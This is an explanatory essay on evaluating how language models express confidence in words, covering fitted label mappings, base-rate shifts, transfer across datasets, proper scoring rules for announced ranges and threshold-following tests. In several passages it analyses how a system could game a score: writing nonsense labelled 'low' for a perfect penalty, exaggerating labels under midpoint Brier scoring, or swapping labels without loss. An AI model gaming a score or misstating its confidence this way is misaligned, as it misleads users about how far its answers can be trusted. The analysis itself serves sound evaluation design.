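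The difference between the two scores is a squared quantity, so it doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident. B and E have fairly similar differences, but readers overestimate the accuracy of B's high-confidence answers by 20 points and underestimate that of E's medium-confidence answers by 22. These errors lead to different losses if, as before, checking an answer costs 1 unit and relying on a wrong one costs 5. Newcomers rely on B's 800 high-confidence answers and lose 400 units more than they would by checking them all. They check E's 500 medium-confidence answers and lose only 50 units more than they would by relying on them. Evaluators should therefore report the gap for each label, with its sign.

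On a small test, the fitted score should come from held-out answers. Otherwise, the difference between it and the score with the readers' values will include noise as well as the amount by which the wording worsens the score. System F, with 100 answers, scores 0.262 with the readers' values and 0.224 with isotonic regression, a difference of 0.038. Its held-out score is 0.233, which reduces the difference to 0.029, so about a quarter of the original difference came from fitting and scoring on the same answers.

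## Whether a mapping holds on new tasks

A mapping fitted on one set of questions can fail on another even if the system uses its labels the same way on both. Suppose System A moves to harder questions and its accuracy falls from 68% to 40%. It still labels 66% of its correct answers high, 26% medium and 7% low, and it still labels 16% of its wrong answers high, 38% medium and 47% low. The counts per 1,000 new questions are then as follows.

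| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 265 | 106 | 29 |
| Wrong | 94 | 225 | 281 |
| Observed accuracy on the new questions | 74% | 32% | 9% |
| Observed accuracy on the old questions | 90% | 60% | 25% |

Answers with every label are now less accurate because a smaller share of answers is correct overall. "Medium" answers used to be right more than half the time and are now right a third of the time. The old fitted mapping had an ECE of zero on its own data and has an ECE of 0.20 here, although A's AUROC is still 0.80.

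The new accuracies follow from the old ones by a short formula. The odds that an answer is right are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. For a given label, these odds equal the odds for all answers together, multiplied by how much more common the label is among correct answers than among wrong ones. Only the first factor has changed, so if $\bar a$ and $\bar a'$ are the old and new base rates and $p_k$ and $p'_k$ the old and new accuracies of label $k$,

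$$\frac{p'_k}{1-p'_k}=\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}\times\frac{\bar a'/(1-\bar a')}{\bar a/(1-\bar a)}.$$

For System A, the last fraction is 0.667 / 2.125, or 0.314, so the odds for "high" fall from 9 to 2.82, a probability of 0.74. The correction cuts A's Brier score on the new questions from 0.211 to 0.168. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives the same correction from Bayes' theorem for classifiers in general.

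The same arithmetic can distort comparisons between models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that if two models state the same overconfident number on every answer, the more accurate one gets the better ECE. To compare models fairly, they reweight one model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matches the other's. Reweighting System A from 68% to 40% accuracy would weight each correct answer by 0.59 and each wrong one by 1.875. This would reproduce the table above, but it would not show how A labels harder questions.

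### When the correction is justified

The correction assumes that the system labels both its correct and its wrong answers as it did before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give a medical example. During a pneumonia outbreak, more patients have the disease but it causes the same symptoms, so a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia. They call this "label shift", where "label" means the diagnosis. The nearest equivalent here is a system that grades answers written by others. If a new batch contains more wrong answers, but of the same kinds as before, the correction should work.

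The opposite assumption is that each label keeps its accuracy and only the mix of labels changes. Suppose the new questions are harder in a way System A recognises, and it labels 150 answers high, 150 medium and 700 low. If the labels are still right 90%, 60% and 25% of the time, overall accuracy is again 40%. The old mapping is still correct, and applying the correction would raise the Brier score from 0.181 to 0.213.

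An evaluator can sometimes tell these cases apart before grading anything. Under the first assumption, the share of low labels must lie between 7%, if every answer is right, and 47%, if every answer is wrong. A share of 70% rules the assumption out. If the shares do look possible, they also give an estimate of the new base rate, which is the idea behind Lipton and colleagues' method. Using the high label alone,

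$$\bar a'=\frac{h'-0.156}{0.662-0.156},$$

where $h'$ is the share of new answers labelled high, and the other numbers are the shares of A's wrong and correct answers with that label. With 1,000 graded answers and 1,000 ungraded ones, this estimate is good to about eight percentage points either way. It is nearly useless for System B, which labels 82% of its correct answers and 75% of its wrong ones high. Dividing by that small difference magnifies any sampling error.

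Real systems may satisfy neither assumption. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, varied difficulty while keeping the task the same. They told eleven models a person's sex and minimum age, and asked for a guess at the age of death and the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supplied the true probabilities. With a 20-year margin, the models stated 80.5% on average, compared with a true figure of 92.0%. With a one-year margin, they stated 34.2%, compared with 9.6%. Confidence fell as the questions got harder, but much less than accuracy did. A mapping fitted only on the easy questions would tend to raise the models' stated probabilities on the hard ones, where they should be lowered.

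As the best achievable accuracy fell by ten points, overconfidence grew by about seven points on average among the six chat models and by less than two among the five reasoning models. The models gave their confidence as numbers, but there is no obvious reason to expect confidence given in words to track difficulty more reliably.

A correct base rate may also fix the average error but leave large errors for particular systems. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, studied software that watches a coding agent and predicts whether it will succeed. Cao trained the software on some agents and applied it to others. For predictions of failure, the base-rate correction reduced the overall gap between confidence and outcome from 10.6 to 4.2 points. But even with the true base rates, gaps of 10 to 14 points remained for three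 combinations of agent and predicted outcome.

### Accuracy per phrase on seven datasets

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, directly tested whether values fitted to confidence words carry over to new tasks. They used five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The seven datasets covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, medicine, law and a mixture of academic subjects. The questions were multiple-choice or yes-or-no. The prompt asked for an answer with a single phrase expressing confidence, and the models chose their own phrases.

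For each model and dataset, the researchers set each phrase's value to the observed accuracy of the training answers given with that phrase. They then used these values to score the test questions of the same dataset and of the other six. As a baseline, they asked the models for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a phrase.

| ECE | Phrases, same dataset | Phrases, other datasets | Stated numbers |
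|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 23.6% | 21.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.7% | 20.4% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.8% | 10.4% | 8.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.6% | 24.8% | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o | 8.6% | 11.8% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.7% | 17.2% | 12.8% |
| Average | 8.2% | 17.7% | 16.6% |

Applying the mapping to another dataset more than doubled the average error. On new datasets, the phrases did worse than stated numbers for six of the seven models, even though the comparison favored the phrases, which had fitted values while the numbers had no correction.

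A constant forecast equal to accuracy on the training questions would probably have had a lower ECE than the 8.2% within a dataset, since ECE doesn't reward separating right answers from wrong ones. The constant forecast would also have carried over badly to datasets with a different accuracy. Without its score, we can't tell whether the phrases carried over better than no labels.

Much of the change probably comes from the base rate. A phrase's accuracy on a dataset correlated with the model's overall accuracy there at 0.76 on average, as the formula predicts. But the formula multiplies every phrase's odds by the same amount, so it can't explain why the order of the phrases also changed a great deal. Liu and colleagues ranked the phrases by accuracy on each dataset and compared the rankings for every pair of datasets. The average rank correlation was only 0.21, and the best model reached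 0.37.

They suggest that differences in difficulty are one cause. The rank correlation between an easy and a hard set of mathematics problems was 0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.26 for Mistral. Both correlations are low, but they are higher than the average of about 0.11 that each model had over the seven main datasets, so a change of difficulty within one subject may change the order less than a change of subject.

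The phrases also differed little in accuracy. Within a dataset, the accuracies of phrases used at least 100 times typically varied by 12% of their average, while the accuracy of a single phrase varied by 24% of its average across datasets. A user could therefore learn more about whether an answer was correct from the dataset than from the phrase the model had used.

### Internal confidence on eleven datasets

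A phrase that no longer tracks accuracy could still consistently reflect the model's own confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* with 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five sizes of Qwen3. Their eleven datasets included obscure facts, science exams, logical inference and the detection of false answers.

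Like Eikema and colleagues, they estimated internal confidence from agreement among repeated answers. They compared each sentence of a response with 20 further responses and counted unclear cases as half-agreement. Another model extracted the hedging phrases and merged variants such as "possible" and "possibly". They discarded sentences with more than one hedge, then set each phrase's value to the average agreement for the sentences containing it.

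Values fitted on one dataset again did worse on others. The average absolute difference between a phrase's value and the confidence in individual sentences was about 0.12 within a dataset and 0.20 across datasets. (Unlike an ECE, this difference would be above zero even if a phrase's average confidence were the same on every dataset, because sentences with the same phrase differ in confidence.) For Qwen3-32B, the average confidence behind "likely" ranged from 0.57 on a set of difficult factual questions to 0.96 on science exam questions. The model's average confidence was higher for "possibly" on the science questions (0.86) than for "probably" on questions about little-known people and works (0.66).

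The order of the phrases was less consistent across datasets when Liu and Cohan stopped counting the absence of a hedge as a label. With that label included, the rank correlation between datasets averaged 0.73 and was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models, which suggested a much more stable order than in the earlier study. Without it, the average dropped to 0.39 and the correlation fell for 11 models. Gemini 3 Flash's correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.03.

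One stable label can have this effect because there are few labels to rank. If one of $n$ labels always ranks first and the rest are in random order, the expected rank correlation is $3/(n+1)$. With five labels that is 0.5, even though four of them have no consistent meaning. The distinction between hedging and not hedging is still useful to a reader, but it doesn't support a finer mapping.

### How far the two studies disagree

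The correlations of 0.21 and 0.73 need not conflict, because the first study ranked phrases by observed accuracy and the second by internal confidence. If a model repeats its misconceptions on one subject but not on another, its phrases could have the same order on both subjects when ranked by internal confidence, but a different order on each when ranked by accuracy.

Llama-3.1-8B is the one model in both studies, which makes the comparison a little cleaner.

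| Rank correlation between datasets | Liu and colleagues, accuracy | Liu and Cohan, internal confidence | Liu and Cohan, without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Average of all models in the study | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.39 |

Leaving out the unhedged sentences removes most of the gap. Including them can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also grouped answers without a phrase under a separate label. Such answers may have been rarer in their study, since their prompt asked for one phrase in every answer, while Liu and Cohan asked for at most one per sentence in responses of up to three sentences.

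The studies also averaged correlations differently. Liu and Cohan used Fisher's transformation, which gives high correlations more weight, while Liu and colleagues used the plain average. For two correlations of 0.20 and 0.95, the plain average is 0.58 and Fisher's is 0.77. Accuracy is also noisier than agreement among 20 samples, because each answer is either right or wrong, and noise distorts rankings. But the average correlation in the earlier study stayed at 0.21 when the researchers kept only phrases with at least 100 uses, so noise from rare phrases is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

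In both studies, a phrase's value on one dataset poorly predicts its value on another. The earlier study is more relevant to an evaluator who wants to predict accuracy. The later one suggests that translating the model's words better won't be enough to fix the problem, because the words don't track the model's own confidence consistently either.

### A transfer test

An evaluator can test whether a mapping holds by fixing it on one set of questions and scoring it, unchanged, on others. The evaluator has to fix everything that affects the numbers, including the list of phrases, the rules for merging them and the treatment of answers with no label. Where possible, each new test should differ from the first in only one respect, such as subject, difficulty, prompt or model version. For a new model version, the evaluator can reuse the same questions, so that any change comes from the model.

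The fixed mapping has to be compared with other forecasts. A constant forecast at the old base rate is what the evaluator could have predicted without any confidence labels. A constant forecast at the new base rate is a harder standard because it uses the new grades. Comparing the mapping with the values readers assign to the labels shows whether fitting improved the score, and refitting it on the new answers shows the best score the labels could have reached.

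The table shows how the test applies to System A in three situations. Accuracy falls to 40% in the first two. A's labelling habits stay the same in the first, and each label's accuracy stays the same in the second. In the third, a model update leaves accuracy at 68% but makes A use its labels as System B does.

| Brier score on the new answers | Same labelling habits | Same accuracy per label | Updated model |
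|---|---|---|---|
| A's old fitted mapping | 0.211 | 0.181 | 0.252 |
| Readers' values (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.216 | 0.183 | 0.251 |
| Constant, old base rate | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.218 |
| Constant, new base rate | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.218 |
| Old mapping with base-rate correction | 0.168 | 0.213 | 0.252 |
| Mapping refitted on the new answers | 0.168 | 0.181 | 0.216 |

In the first situation, the old mapping is badly calibrated but still beats both constants, so A's labels remain useful. The update is more serious because the problem doesn't show up in overall accuracy, the base-rate correction does nothing, and using the old mapping is now worse than ignoring the labels. Refitting barely helps, which shows that the labels have lost most of their information and that assigning them new probabilities can't restore it.

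The readers' values matter more for System E, whose fitted mapping had a clearly better Brier score on the original questions. If E's accuracy falls to 40% on new questions and its labelling habits stay the same, its medium answers are right 59% of the time instead of 82%. Readers expect almost exactly 59%, so their values now score better than the fitted mapping, at 0.168 against 0.181. An evaluator who tested only on the original kind of question would have recommended the worse mapping for the new kind.

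Fitting can also make results worse on real data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a method that learns from agreement between a model's answers. One version, based on token probabilities, was well calibrated on data like the data it was fitted on. But when the researchers fitted it on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on another, it did worse than the raw token probabilities.

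Neither study of phrases covers all four kinds of change. Liu and colleagues tried five versions of their prompt on two models and found little difference in their summary measures. Liu and Cohan told four models that they had excellent awareness of their own uncertainty, and the internal confidence levels associated with different phrases became more similar. Both teams computed new values for each prompt, so neither result shows what happens when the developer changes the prompt but the evaluator keeps the old mapping.

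The evaluator should report results separately for each new set of tasks, because an average can hide one bad failure, as Cao's pooled figures did. Refitting the mapping for each set would credit the system with the evaluator's knowledge of which sets are hard. The evaluator should also report how often the system used each label. Cao wanted to check the overconfident success predictions for GPT-5-mini on a second benchmark, but could not because the software made no confident predictions of success there.

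### Rare phrases

Systems that choose their own words produce many phrases that appear only a few times. Liu and colleagues excluded phrases with fewer than ten uses when they compared values and rankings. They estimated the uncertainty in a phrase's accuracy at about ±23 percentage points for ten uses, ±10 for 50 and ±5 for 200. Those figures match the standard margin of error when answers using the phrase are right about 84% of the time. When the answers are right half the time, the margins are ±31, ±14 and ±7 points.

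Testing whether a mapping holds on new tasks takes more answers than measuring a single accuracy, because the accuracies on the old and new tasks are both uncertain. If answers given with a certain phrase are correct 84% of the time, and each set contains 50 of them, the two measured accuracies can differ by 14 points by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in accuracy of System A's "high" answers from 90% to 74%, an evaluator needs about 85 such answers in each set.

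A minimum count also affects which phrases get tested. Both studies compared a phrase across all their datasets only if it was used at least ten times in each, which excludes any phrase that a model uses mainly for one subject. This requirement may also exclude the strongest expressions of doubt if models seldom use them. Liu and colleagues considered phrases with ten or more uses and found a phrase with an accuracy below 10% in only four of 49 combinations of model and dataset.

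Dropping rare phrases is reasonable when studying the phrases themselves, but a score for the system has to cover every answer. Liu and colleagues kept all phrases when computing ECE, arguing that rare ones have little effect on the total. That is true if the rare phrases together account for a small share of the answers. But fifty phrases used four times each would make up a fifth of 1,000 answers, and their fitted values would be mostly noise.

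The evaluator can shrink these values towards the readers' values, or merge rare phrases with common ones of similar meaning before seeing any grades. Answers to the new questions may also contain phrases that never appeared in the first set, so the mapping needs a rule for those too. Michael and colleagues had no rule for scoring 54 cases in which a model wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure" where they had asked for a number. They left those answers out because they thought it improper to invent a rule afterwards.

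## Fixing what labels mean before the test

An evaluator who controls the prompt can define the labels before the system answers. The prompt might set "low" as a probability of being correct from 0 to 0.5, "medium" as 0.5 to 0.8 and "high" as above 0.8. If the system's "high" answers are right only 70% of the time, the evaluator can fairly count that as the system's error.

Announcing the ranges also lets the system work out which label has the best expected score, so the evaluator needs a scoring rule under which that label is the honest one.

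### A proper score for ranges

A score for ranges is proper if a forecaster who believes an answer is correct with probability $q$ always expects the lowest penalty from the label whose range contains $q$. Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, worked out the form every such score must have. They assume the forecaster has an exact probability in mind but must report a range, as many weather services do.

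The form follows from what happens at the boundaries. A forecaster whose belief is exactly on the boundary $a$ between two labels must expect the same penalty from both. Otherwise someone slightly to one side of it would do better with the wrong label. Moving up one label must therefore save an amount proportional to $1-a$ if the answer is correct and cost an amount proportional to $a$ if it is wrong. Adding up these steps gives the penalty for label $k$, counting from the lowest:

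$$s(k,x)=f(x)-\sum_{i<k}\gamma_i\,(x-a_i).$$

Here $x$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $a_i$ is the $i$th boundary, and $\gamma_i$ is a positive weight for how much that boundary matters. The term $f(x)$ can be anything, because it is the same for every label.

The penalties below use boundaries at 0.5 and 0.8, equal weights of 1 and $f(x)=0$. Lower is better, so a negative penalty is a reward.

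| | If correct | If wrong | Expected at a belief of 0.5 | Expected at a belief of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| High | −0.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

A forecaster at 0.5 expects the same penalty from low and medium, and one at 0.8 expects the same penalty from medium and high. Between those probabilities, medium has the lowest expected penalty. At 0.7, for example, the expected penalty is −0.2 for medium, −0.1 for high and 0 for low.

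Suppose Systems A and B had been given these ranges before the test. A's average penalty would be −0.280 and B's −0.098, while a system that called every answer "medium" would get −0.180. A's labels were right 90%, 60% and 25% of the time, which puts each one inside its announced range, so renaming them couldn't improve the score. B's "high" and "low" answers were right 70% and 54% of the time, so both belong under "medium". Mislabelling them raises B's average penalty by 0.082, and because the ranges were announced in advance, the evaluator's choice of numbers doesn't explain the increase.

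### Why midpoints can reward misreporting

Using the Brier score with the middle of each range as the label's probability can reward exaggeration. Suppose "low", "medium" and "high" mean 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1, with midpoints of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.95. A forecaster who believes 0.85 should say "medium". But 0.85 is closer to 0.95 than to 0.70, so "high" has the better expected Brier score, 0.1375 compared with 0.15 for "medium". The same problem affects any belief between 0.825 and 0.9.

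The forecaster switches labels halfway between the two midpoints, which is the boundary only if the two ranges are equally wide. Otherwise the switch happens inside the wider range, away from the boundary by a quarter of the difference in their widths. Mitchell and Ferro prove that midpoints are safe with the Brier score if and only if all the ranges have the same width.

An evaluator with unequal ranges can sometimes keep the Brier score by choosing other numbers for the labels. For boundaries at 0.5 and 0.8, the values 0.35, 0.65 and 0.95 work, because each boundary is halfway between two adjacent values. The resulting Brier scores are 0.6 times the penalties in the table, plus an amount that depends only on whether the answer was correct. A wide range between two narrow ones can make this impossible. Mitchell and Ferro offer a version of the Brier score that works for any ranges, in which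 the penalty is $(x-a_{k-1})(x-a_k)$ for a label that runs from $a_{k-1}$ to $a_k$.

The same reasoning applies when an evaluator announces a single number for each label. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a version of the Brier score to train language models to state their confidence, and proves that the best choice is the available value closest to the true probability. Announcing 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for low, medium and high therefore creates the same incentives as announcing ranges with boundaries at 0.45 and 0.75.

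### Tests on rain forecasts

Mitchell and Ferro tested how much midpoints matter in practice using probability forecasts of rain from the UK Met Office and the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. The British data covered two sites over about two years, and the Australian data covered 18 sites over 290 days. Both agencies use ranges of unequal width. For each forecast, Mitchell and Ferro calculated which range a forecaster would report to get the best expected midpoint score.

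This simulated forecaster misreported 5% of the 12-hour forecasts for Heathrow and 11.5% of those for Perth. The researchers put the overall rate at roughly 0 to 15%. The reported range was always next to the honest one. At Perth, misreporting made the forecasts more extreme at both ends of the scale, where the ranges are narrowest.

Measured skill, the improvement over a forecast based on the local climate, hardly changed. That makes sense because misreporting improves the expected score only near a boundary, where the two labels score almost the same on average. Mitchell and Ferro still object to midpoints because the score then measures the published forecast rather than the forecaster's belief.

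The effect could be larger for language models. Their stated confidence bunches near the top of the scale, where an evaluator might also want a narrow range for "high". A model that was 85% sure of most of its answers would have a reason to mislabel most of them.

### Boundaries that follow from costs

*A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2022) bases the boundaries between weather warning levels on the relative severity of missed events and false alarms. If a missed event is three times as bad as a false alarm, forecasters should warn whenever the probability exceeds 25%. The service's designers choose this ratio first, and it then determines the scoring penalties.

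One test of the method used two years of rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales, with one warning tier for more than 50 mm in a day and a higher one for more than 100 mm. A miss carried three times the penalty of a false alarm, and errors at the upper threshold counted four times as much as errors at the lower. An automated system and the official forecasts, which meteorologists edit, had nearly the same average penalty, but misses made up 87% of the automated system's penalty and 49% of the official forecasts'. Of the 114 cases with more than 100 mm, the official forecasts gave the top warning in 65 and the automated system in 27. The official forecasts also gave 154 top warnings that were too high, compared with 21 from the automated system.

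The tiers in this example are amounts of rain, but the same link between losses and boundaries applies to confidence labels. The user who loses 1 unit by checking an answer and 5 by relying on a wrong one should stop checking at 80%, so if "high" means "no need to check", its range should start at 0.8. In the table of penalties, moving from medium to high lowers the penalty by 0.2 if the answer is right and raises it by 0.8 if it is wrong. The user's losses have the same one-to-four ratio, since skipping a check loses 1 unit less on a right answer and 4 more on a wrong one.

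The consequences of errors also affect the weights. The weights don't change which label is honest, but they can change which system wins. With equal weights, the −0.290 scored by System E, whose medium answers were right 82% of the time, narrowly beats A's −0.280. If the boundary at 0.8 counts twice as much as the one at 0.5, A wins by −0.330 to −0.325. Announcing the ranges fixes what the labels mean, but the evaluator can still decide which distinctions matter most.

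Taggart and colleagues also give penalties for labels such as a "low", "medium" or "high" chance of lightning. With boundaries at 0.5 and 0.8 and equal weights, their penalties match those in the table, plus 0.7 whenever the event happens. The extra 0.7 makes no difference to weather forecasters, who can't choose whether lightning strikes. But a system that answers questions chooses its answers, so if each correct answer adds 0.7 to its penalty, it can get a perfect score of zero by writing nonsense and labelling it "low". An honest answer it is 90% sure of has an expected penalty of 0.13. The ordinary Brier score can be gamed in the same way. Under the penalties in the table, the honest answer does better than nonsense, with an expected penalty of −0.5 compared with 0.

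### What each mapping gives a system reason to do

A developer may train a system to do well on whatever score evaluators use, so what the score rewards matters. Under a fitted mapping with no constraint on order, swapping "high" and "low" leaves System A's score unchanged, so training on that score would not teach A to use either word as readers do. With announced ranges, the swap raises A's average penalty from −0.28 to 0.13.

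Requiring the fitted mapping to keep the labels in order discourages the swap, but doesn't tie a label to any particular level of confidence. On a scale with five tiers, a system could use the bottom three exactly as A uses low, medium and high, without scoring any worse. Its third-tier answers would be right 90% of the time, so someone who read that tier as "medium" would be badly misled about how reliable they are.

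Announced ranges encourage a system to use labels in their ordinary sense only if the evaluator bases those ranges on ordinary usage. A system can also learn a scale whose labels are arbitrary. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) first trained a model on five labels from "lowest" to "highest", then found that it did very slightly better with "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom". Users of such a system would need a key to know that "tom" means above 80%.

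### Training a model to use a scale

Lin and colleagues measured GPT-3's accuracy on each type of simple arithmetic question, such as adding two numbers of a given length, and trained it to attach the label for that accuracy to its answers. Each label covered a range 0.2 wide, so scoring it at its midpoint could misstate the measured accuracy by at most 0.1. The training questions all involved addition or subtraction, and the test questions were of other kinds.

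| Brier score | Questions with several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to use labels | 0.290 | 0.127 |
| Trained to use numbers | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Constant, accuracy on the training questions | 0.341 | 0.153 |
| Constant, accuracy on the test questions | about 0.244 | about 0.146 |

The last row follows from the constant forecast's published errors. The labels beat the old constant on both tests, so the model had learned something that carried over. The new constant was harder to beat. Labels beat it only on multiplication and division, and numbers only on the questions with several right answers. The training targets were also crude. Every question of the same type got the same label, so 10 × 10 = 100 could get a low label just because the model does poorly on most two-digit multiplications.

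In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) set confidence targets question by question. They sampled 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and used each group's share of the samples as a first estimate of confidence. They corrected these shares with isotonic regression on graded answers, divided the results into five equal ranges from "very low" to "very high", and trained the model to write the matching label after its answer. The trained model needs to answer only once.

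They compared the trained models with the same models without that training, which were only asked for a label. In the table, "confident answers" are those labelled "high" or "very high", which should mean a probability above 0.6.

| Asked → trained | AUROC | Accuracy of confident answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 0.587 → 0.693 | 64% → 77% | 64% → 60% |
| Llama-3B, MMLU | 0.548 → 0.743 | 65% → 76% | 61% → 53% |
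| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA | 0.539 → 0.632 | 74% → 80% | 72% → 71% |
| Llama-3B, SocialIQA | 0.545 → 0.784 | 71% → 83% | 69% → 65% |

Discrimination improved in every case, which could not have been achieved by changing the numbers assigned to the labels. Before training, Llama's lowest-confidence answers on SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, were right slightly more often than its highest-confidence answers (68% against 65%). However, training also lowered overall accuracy in all four cases, by eight points for Llama on MMLU. This may be partly because the training data included some wrong answers with low labels.

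Hager and colleagues didn't report an ECE because, they said, their five labels had no obvious numerical values. But they had built the labels from equal ranges, so they could have used the midpoints 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which would have been safe for computing the Brier score. Their method has not been tested on models above 8 billion parameters or on kinds of question that were not in the training data.

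### Does the test measure confidence or obedience?

When a test announces the confidence range for each label, a system can still do badly because it misjudges its answers or because it doesn't apply the scale. For the simplest case, a single boundary, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions state a threshold $t$ and tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$, so answering has a positive expected score exactly when the probability of being correct exceeds $t$.

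Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested an equivalent rule on twelve versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, the share of questions the models declined rose from 20% to 91% when the prompt also told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them decline more questions, but the share they declined fell by less than one percentage point with that instruction and by 5.5 points without it.

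Moon then told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they didn't have to estimate it themselves. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.46. But when Qwen3-14B had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share it declined only from 63% to 66%. An evaluator should run a control that supplies the probability, but a model that passes it may still not apply the threshold to its own answers.

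More capable models probably follow such rules better. Moon notes that four frontier models in an earlier case study declined more questions as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they would all have scored higher by declining every question.

Training on thresholds has had mixed results. Moon trained one model at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and it then answered 17% of questions at 0.3 but 31% at the stricter 0.5. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reviews two explanations for similar failures. One is that varying the threshold over the whole scale during training makes a consistent strategy hard to learn, and the other is that a single model lacks the capacity to handle every penalty at once.

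When a prompt defines many labels by numeric ranges, an evaluator can check each label's observed accuracy against its range. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* listed ten classes with their ranges, such as "Likely" (0.6–0.7). Each range was 0.1 wide, so no value in it is more than 0.05 from the midpoint. If the ECE is above 0.05 when each class is scored at its midpoint, at least one label's observed accuracy must be outside its range.

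### Labels in ordinary use

A system that follows an announced scale perfectly may still use "likely" differently when no scale is in the prompt, which is how most people meet it. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, provide some evidence on how much the scale matters. They asked open models for their confidence in three ways: with ten phrases and their ranges, with the phrases alone, and as a plain number. The table averages seven models on 1,000 questions from each of two sets of factual questions. (It leaves out an eighth, whose published results with ranges duplicate another model's.)

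| | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases with ranges | 0.104 | 0.738 | 0.277 | 0.696 |
| Phrases alone | 0.101 | 0.749 | 0.259 | 0.704 |
| Numbers | 0.157 | 0.775 | 0.335 | 0.719 |

Adding the ranges made almost no difference. The models may not have used them, or an ordered list of ten phrases may already suggest ten equal steps. Either way, the models were choosing from a list, so the result doesn't show how they hedge in conversation. To measure that, an evaluator has to collect ordinary answers and score them with the readers' values.

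Announced ranges do not help score reports that already exist. An evaluator who decides today that "likely" meant 0.6 to 0.8 in last year's reports is choosing the mapping after the fact, and could pick the range that gives a preferred score. The exception is a report whose writer was following a published scale, as the US intelligence analysts in Wintle and colleagues' study were.

### Asking for a number instead

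An evaluator who can change the prompt could instead ask for a probability. The ordinary Brier score then applies, with no ranges to choose. Developers can also train on that score directly, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses proper scores in this way to train models that reason about their own uncertainty. In Yoon and colleagues' results, numbers separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than phrases did, but were clearly worse calibrated.

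Scoring exact probabilities instead of ranges still requires choosing how much weight each boundary gets. Mitchell and Ferro show that as the ranges become narrower, a score for ranges turns into a score for exact probabilities. If every possible boundary counts equally, the result is the Brier score. It gives as much weight to telling 10% from 20% as to telling 75% from 85%, even if users only use an 80% threshold to decide whether to check an answer.

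Asking for numbers also tests something other than the words users see. A model could give accurate percentages and still write "I think" before answers it is nearly certain of. Answers would still cluster on a few values, because models tend to reuse the same round numbers.

A single number may also be more precise than the system's belief. A system that puts its chance of being right between 0.6 and 0.9 might reasonably report that whole range. Mitchell and Ferro's result doesn't cover this case, because it assumes an exact belief behind every label. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove that no fixed score can reward honest reports of such ranges. A score that made an honest range at least as good as any other report, whichever probability inside the range is right, would have to be the same for every report.

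Singh and colleagues have the person who will use the forecast randomly pick a rule for acting on a range of probabilities, such as taking its average or assuming the worst. The user announces only the odds of each rule in advance, which makes reporting the true range the forecaster's best strategy. A forecaster who knew the exact rule could replace the range with a single probability that leads to the same decision.
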